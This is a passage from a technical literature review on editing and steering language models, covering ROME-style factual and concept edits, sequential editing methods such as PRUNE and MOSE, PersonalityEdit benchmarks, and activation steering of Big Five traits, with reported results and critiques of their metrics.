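Even a correct, freely written answer doesn't show that the model has taken in what the edit means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that methods in the ROME family encourage shortcuts. These methods look for a small change $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ that minimises

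$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|_2,$$

where $k_i$ is the model's internal representation of the subject and $m_i$ is a representation that leads to the desired answer. The objective rewards the model for giving the new answer when the subject appears, but contains no examples of when the new answer would be wrong. Liu and colleagues compare this to adversarial attacks, which find small, meaningless changes to an input that alter a model's output.

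One of their edits changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the model has learned the new fact, it should not write "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The researchers tested nine methods on four datasets with two models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and the Multi-CounterFact dataset, the edited answer appeared 98.2% of the time after the ordinary prompt and 69.4% after the negated one. When they put the "not" in the edit and left it out of the test prompt, the model still gave the edited answer 81.5% of the time.

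They also turned the edited facts into true-or-false questions. On the same dataset, MEMIT's edits to Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93.4% of the time when the model had to produce the new answer, but only 37.3% of the time when it had to judge whether the new fact was true. Random guessing would score about 50% on the true-or-false questions.

The paper overstates how general the negation failure is. Liu and colleagues write that every method collapses on every dataset, but on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3 gave the edited answer to a negated prompt only 4% to 8% of the time. Their main results don't include unedited models for comparison, so some errors may come from a more general difficulty with negation. The large number of edits may also have added to the damage.

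They did not test definitions, but a shortcut would fit the fine-tuning results in ConceptEdit. A model could learn to complete "The definition of military person is" with a sentence about horse racing without changing its answers to yes-or-no questions about generals. ROME's higher Instance Change is harder to interpret because nobody checked whether the edited model classified jockeys as military persons.

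### Repeated edits and later tests

Concept edits fade quickly when applied one after another. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, used ROME to make a series of ConceptEdit edits to LLaMA-2 7B. The model gave the new definition 49% of the time after 20 edits and 10% after 200, while Instance Change fell from 25% to −9%. Edit success and the model's general abilities both declined faster than with factual edits.

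Ma and colleagues link the decline to the growing condition number of the edited weight matrix, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The higher this ratio, the more a further edit can disturb stored knowledge. Their method, PRUNE, shrinks the largest components of the accumulated change. With PRUNE, the model still gave 36% of the new definitions after 200 edits.

The PRUNE results also suggest that a higher Instance Change score may not mean the model is using the new definition. As the number of edits rose from 100 to 200, the share of new definitions that the model gave fell from 46% to 36%, but Instance Change rose from 20% to 32%. If a "no" reliably came from the new definition, the two scores should not move in opposite directions.

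MOSE, from *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), keeps the condition number of the weights constant. It multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix, which acts like a rotation or reflection, instead of adding a change to them. After 4,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE had 78.6% reliability on ConceptEdit's different-superclass edits, while ROME and MEMIT scored zero. After the same number of factual edits from CounterFact, MOSE's reliability was 98.9%, so concepts were still harder to edit.

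A run of 4,000 edits presumably redefines many of ConceptEdit's 452 concepts more than once, which makes the score harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues' main results cover reliability, generalization and locality but not Instance Change, so they show that a model can retain many new definitions but not that it uses them to classify instances.

In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) similarly say that earlier evaluations focus on whether the definition changed and neglect the model's related beliefs. Their benchmark uses relational reasoning to test concept edits.

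Another option is to include instances in the edit itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for commonsense knowledge in *CONKE*. They had GPT-4o turn each statement into a more general one and then into new specific cases, which produced about 160,000 pieces of knowledge for editing. Models edited with this expanded set gave more plausible answers than models edited without it. For "military person", a similar approach would state that Wheeler no longer belongs and that a particular jockey now does. But this gives up much of the appeal of editing concepts, which was to change many instances with a single edit.

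## Can editing change the personality a model shows on one topic?

Editing can change the personality a model shows on one topic, but in the group's tests the methods that did this also disturbed the model's answers on other topics. In *Editing Personality for LLMs*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that adding text to the prompt usually made the model's opinion show the requested trait. MEND, which changes the weights, did no better than chance, and SERAC, which adds a memory, could not produce fluent text.

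Each edit in their benchmark, PersonalityEdit, pairs a topic with a trait, such as Coldplay with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood. Before the edit, the small model GPT-J gives inconsistent opinions of Coldplay. One answer is that the music is good but the songs are not, and another is that Coldplay is one of the best bands. After the edit, the model should give a neurotic opinion, such as feeling overwhelmed by the hype around the band. Its opinion of the French city of Arras should stay the same.

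For edits about Arras, the dataset has an example opinion for each trait. In the extraverted one, Arras is worth visiting for its blend of history and culture. In the agreeable one, it offers a welcome chance to learn from the past and make moral choices. In the neurotic one, Arras might be beautiful, but beautiful places don't always bring happiness.

### Choosing the traits and writing the opinions

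Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Mao and colleagues wanted traits that show clearly in a short opinion and are easy to tell apart. They had GPT-4 write opinions on 30 topics for all five traits, then rate each opinion for every trait. Conscientiousness scored high even in opinions meant to show another trait, so they dropped it. Openness overlapped with agreeableness, and they kept agreeableness because it was easier to distinguish from extraversion and neuroticism.

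Earlier attempts to give models a personality often used a fixed persona prompt, which affects everything the model writes. PersonalityEdit limits the change to one topic. An older editing dataset, ConvSent, also works topic by topic, but it covers only edits that make opinions more positive or negative. To cover more than sentiment, Mao and colleagues divided each trait into facets, such as anxiety and depression for neuroticism, or cheerfulness and assertiveness for extraversion.

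The traits still overlap with sentiment. In one of the paper's examples, an edit towards neuroticism turns an enthusiastic opinion of the football club Shakhtar Donetsk into an indifferent one, which a reader could just call less positive.

GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's 18,000 opinions, nine on each of 2,000 topics. The researchers took the topics from ConvSent and left out those with few Wikipedia views, because models tend to answer better about popular subjects. They checked the opinions on the first 200 topics by hand and used them to train a classifier, which filtered the rest. Graduate students in the lab checked part of what remained. The benchmark uses 1,600 topics for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing.

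### How the researchers measured a change of personality

Two of the measures use the opinions that GPT-4 had already written, so the edited model doesn't have to write anything. Edit success combines two quantities:

$$z_{\text{trait}} = \sigma\big(\ell_e(y_+) - \ell_e(y_-)\big), \qquad z_{\text{topic}} = \min\{1,\ \exp(\ell_e(y_+) - \ell_b(y_+))\}$$

$$\text{Edit success} = z_{\text{trait}} \cdot z_{\text{topic}}$$

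Here $y_+$ is an opinion with the target trait and $y_-$ is one with a different trait. An opinion's average log-probability per token is $\ell$, under either the edited model ($e$) or the original one ($b$), and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first quantity is high if the edited model gives the target opinion a higher $\ell$ than the other one. The second falls below 1 if the edit made the target opinion less likely.

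Drawdown measures unwanted change on other topics $t'$:

$$\text{Drawdown} = \mathbb{E}_{t'}\ \text{KL}\big(f_b(\cdot \mid x^{t'}) \,\|\, f_e(\cdot \mid x^{t'})\big)$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the original and edited models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities differ more, so lower drawdown is better.

Accuracy and the adjective rating instead use opinions that the edited model writes. For accuracy, a second classifier assigns each opinion to one of the three traits, and accuracy is how often it picks the target trait. This classifier was right on 97.75% of GPT-4's test opinions, but it has no "none of these" option, so it assigns a trait even to a bland opinion. For the adjective rating, GPT-4 scores from 1 to 5 how well a list of adjectives, such as "tense" and "irritable" for neuroticism, fits the opinion. The result is the rating after the edit minus the rating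 before it.

### Prompts worked best and disturbed other topics most

These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Method | Edit success | Drawdown | Accuracy (%) | Change in adjective rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.486 | 0.008 | 29.8 | 0.28 |
| SERAC | 0.517 | 0.002 | no fluent text | no fluent text |
| PROMPT | 0.353 | 0.238 | 68.5 | 0.71 |
| IKE | 0.458 | 0.141 | 72.0 | 0.77 |

IKE and PROMPT, which only add text to the prompt, produced the right trait about 70% of the time. MEND did so 29.8% of the time, slightly below the one-in-three rate expected from guessing, even after the researchers discarded its incoherent outputs.

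Ranking the methods by edit success and drawdown gives almost the opposite order. SERAC did best on both but couldn't write a fluent opinion. As with ConceptEdit's definitions, a good score on prewritten text did not mean the model could write good text itself.

The formula for edit success helps explain this. In an unedited model, $z_{\text{topic}}$ is exactly 1, and $z_{\text{trait}}$ averages 0.5 if the test uses every pair of traits in both directions. The model would therefore score about 0.5, with a perfect drawdown of 0. On Llama-2-7B-chat, SERAC barely exceeded that score and the other three methods fell below it. PROMPT and IKE probably lost points because they led the model to express the trait in its own words, which can make GPT-4's particular sentences less likely.

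The prompt methods had much higher drawdown. IKE's was about 18 times MEND's, and PROMPT's was about 30 times MEND's. The text about the edited topic was presumably still in the prompt when the researchers asked about other topics. IKE's worked examples may have helped to limit drawdown, since IKE's was lower than PROMPT's on every model tested.

A larger model didn't help much. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, IKE reached 71.5% and PROMPT 60.5%. On GPT-J, an older model without chat training, no method exceeded 39.3%, so how well prompts work may depend on how well a model follows instructions.

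Before editing, the models mostly sounded extraverted or neurotic and seldom agreeable. But when the researchers edited Llama-2-7B-chat with IKE, it produced agreeableness more accurately than any other trait. So IKE was not just reproducing traits the model already tended to show.

Mao and colleagues also compared GPT-4's adjective ratings with human ratings, using opinions on 30 topics. GPT-4 tended to give a 3 even when the opinion clearly matched or contradicted the trait, whereas people would give a 5 or a 1, so the adjective rating may understate some changes. For the two opinions of Shakhtar Donetsk, GPT-4's rating for neuroticism rose from 3 to 4, while the human rating rose from 2 to 4. For an edit towards extraversion on the German city of Friedrichshafen, both ratings rose from 3 to 5.

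### Is this a personality or a style?

The tests measure the style of opinions in answers to one kind of question. In people, a personality trait persists across situations. The researchers did not test whether an edited model would still seem neurotic about Coldplay later in a long conversation, or when planning a trip to a concert. With IKE and PROMPT, the change also disappears once the extra text is removed.

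The researchers noticed that models edited towards neuroticism kept repeating phrases such as "I'm just not" and "is just so" in their opinions, which suggests the models were following a formula. This fits the researchers' caution that the task only simulates changes in behaviour.

### Can an edit hold up against a conflicting prompt?

If an edit changes something more lasting than the wording of one answer, it should still work when the model is prompted to show a different personality. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, using the topics from PersonalityEdit. They prompted the model to show one trait while editing it toward another.

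Their method changes the model's internal activations as it writes, leaving the weights alone. They first trained a simple classifier at each layer to recognise the three traits from the activation $R$. The classifier for the target trait has weights $w$ and a bias $b$, and it draws a flat boundary between activations with the trait and those without it. If an activation is on the wrong side, the method adds

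$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(\hat p) - b - w^\top R}{\|w\|} \cdot \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The first fraction is the distance needed for the classifier to assign the target trait a chosen probability $\hat p$, and the second is the direction that crosses the boundary most directly. The method repeats this at every layer for every new token, so each response takes about three times as long.

On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this method produced the target trait 44.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for IKE and 30.3% for MEND. The results were very uneven. The method turned agreeable responses neurotic 48.6% of the time, but turned neurotic responses agreeable only 3.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for IKE. Ju and colleagues point out that the two traits are far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them. But that distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain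 why one change was so much harder.

Their results also suggest why MEND does about as well as guessing. On Llama-2-7B-chat, MEND succeeded at least 93% of the time when the target trait was extraversion and never when it was another trait. It seems to have made the model sound extraverted whatever the target was, so its average success rate was close to one in three.

In one example, the prompt requested an extraverted opinion of Murano, the Venetian island known for its glass, while the edit was meant to produce neuroticism. The model called the island "the epitome of Venetian anxiety" and filled its answer with written sighs, gulps and shudders. The model's behaviour clearly changed, but it looks more like an actor playing an anxious person than a stable trait.

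Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, edited the weights instead. Their method, PALETTE, treats statements about "I" as facts and rewrites them with a variant of ROME. For example, it changes the continuation of "I usually feel more persuaded by" from emotional appeals to factual arguments. Twelve such edits are meant to move the model from "feeling" to "thinking", two categories in the Myers-Briggs personality test. Unlike the edits in PersonalityEdit, these name no topic, so they target the model's general personality.

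On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edits raised the rate of "thinking" responses from 36.5% to 62.0%, while prompting for the same trait lowered it to 30.5%. On Mistral-7B, however, prompting scored higher than the edits in all eight Myers-Briggs categories. Combining the two gave the highest score in every category on both models.

Hwang and colleagues also used prompts that asked for the opposite trait. They report that PALETTE made Qwen more robust on most dimensions, but their measure of robustness is flawed:

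$$R = \frac{1}{|p - 0.5|}$$

Here $p$ is how often the model shows the trait that the opposing prompt requests. The score is 2 both for a model that always follows the prompt ($p = 1$) and for one that always keeps its edited trait ($p = 0$). The score is highest for models that show the two traits equally often, so a high score indicates neutrality rather than a lasting edit.

### The group's move from editing to steering

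Chen's group has since put more emphasis on steering, which shifts a model's behaviour while it runs without changing its stored weights. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, including Chen) presents a software toolkit for steering. It lets users adjust the strength of a change or switch it off, whereas the group's earlier toolkit made permanent edits of fixed strength.

One of its main methods runs the model on pairs of contrasting examples, such as positive and negative reviews, and averages the differences between their activations to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations should make its output more positive. On Gemma-2-9B, steering increased the share of positive outputs from 59.4% to 72.8%, while an automatically generated prompt reached 67.0%.

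The researchers list personality as one of the toolkit's uses, but they measured only safety and sentiment. In their one personality example, a model that normally denies being conscious declares that it is alive and has feelings. This changes what the model claims about itself, which is different from changing a Big Five trait.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, also with Chen as a co-author, argue that steering and weight editing are closely related. A layer multiplies its input $h_i$ by weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Both kinds of change fit one formula:

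$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

A weight edit changes $W$ and sometimes $b$, while a steering vector changes only $b$. The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of these changes, so the same researchers could strengthen or weaken either kind and compare the effects.

They measured preference and utility using two answers to each question, one with the desired trait ($A_p$) and one with its opposite ($A_n$). Preference is $\log \frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}$, or how strongly the model favours the first answer. Utility depends on $P(A_p) + P(A_n)$, the total probability of the two answers, and is meant to measure whether the model can still do the task. As weight edits or steering grew stronger, preference at first rose steadily and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the change grew stronger.

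They propose that training keeps activations within a certain region, and that a strong push moves them outside it, where later layers can't process them properly. Curves derived from this idea fit the data closely, with most $R^2$ values above 0.95. But the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, so its close fit only modestly supports the explanation. The utility measure is also narrow, because it counts a shift towards a different but equally good answer as a loss.

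In one test, a two-way classification task about psychopathy, the unsteered models scored 50%. A steering vector made from a simple average difference hardly helped, with scores of 53% on Gemma and 55% on Qwen. Vectors trained with SPLIT, the researchers' own method, reached 99% on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. SPLIT trains the model to prefer the desired answer while keeping both answers likely, which reduces the loss of utility but doesn't remove it.

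### Do prompts override steering?

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and used the scores to find a direction in the activations for each trait. They then asked the model to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. Steering along the extraversion direction moved its choices from one extreme to the other, in uneven steps. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect. It also made little difference to open-ended answers, though the researchers judged these by reading them, without a numerical score.

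In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) got a much better result from steering open-ended answers. They asked 14 models questions such as what to do about children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, and had GPT-5.1 score the answers for each Big Five trait. Steering beat a strong personality prompt in 11 models, and the three exceptions were all versions of Gemma 3. Combining the two beat either alone in 13 models.

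Much of the difference may come from how the researchers applied the steering. Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the input, whereas Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token the model wrote and found that steering fewer tokens weakened the effect. Blas and colleagues also tried a much wider range of strengths, stopping when the text became less fluent. Ju and colleagues, whose method sometimes overcame a conflicting prompt, also made changes at every new token. However, Blas and colleagues did not test steering against conflicting prompts, so their results don't show which would have the stronger effect.

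The best layer to steer may also vary. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) choose one layer in advance for each trait and another for each prompt as it arrives, because a fixed middle layer doesn't work equally well for every model and trait. They report that the Big Five directions share a small common space, while Frising and Balcells found them nearly independent.

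If the directions do overlap, changing one trait should affect others, and Blas and colleagues found that it did. The correlation between the steered trait and the other four, ignoring sign, averaged 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B. These side effects often didn't match how the traits correlate in people.

The steering studies aimed to change a trait in general, so spillover to other topics remains largely untested. A vector for neuroticism would affect an answer about Arras as much as one about Coldplay. A developer could switch it on only for questions about Coldplay, much as SERAC applies a stored edit only to relevant questions, but the result would depend on how reliably the system recognised those questions.
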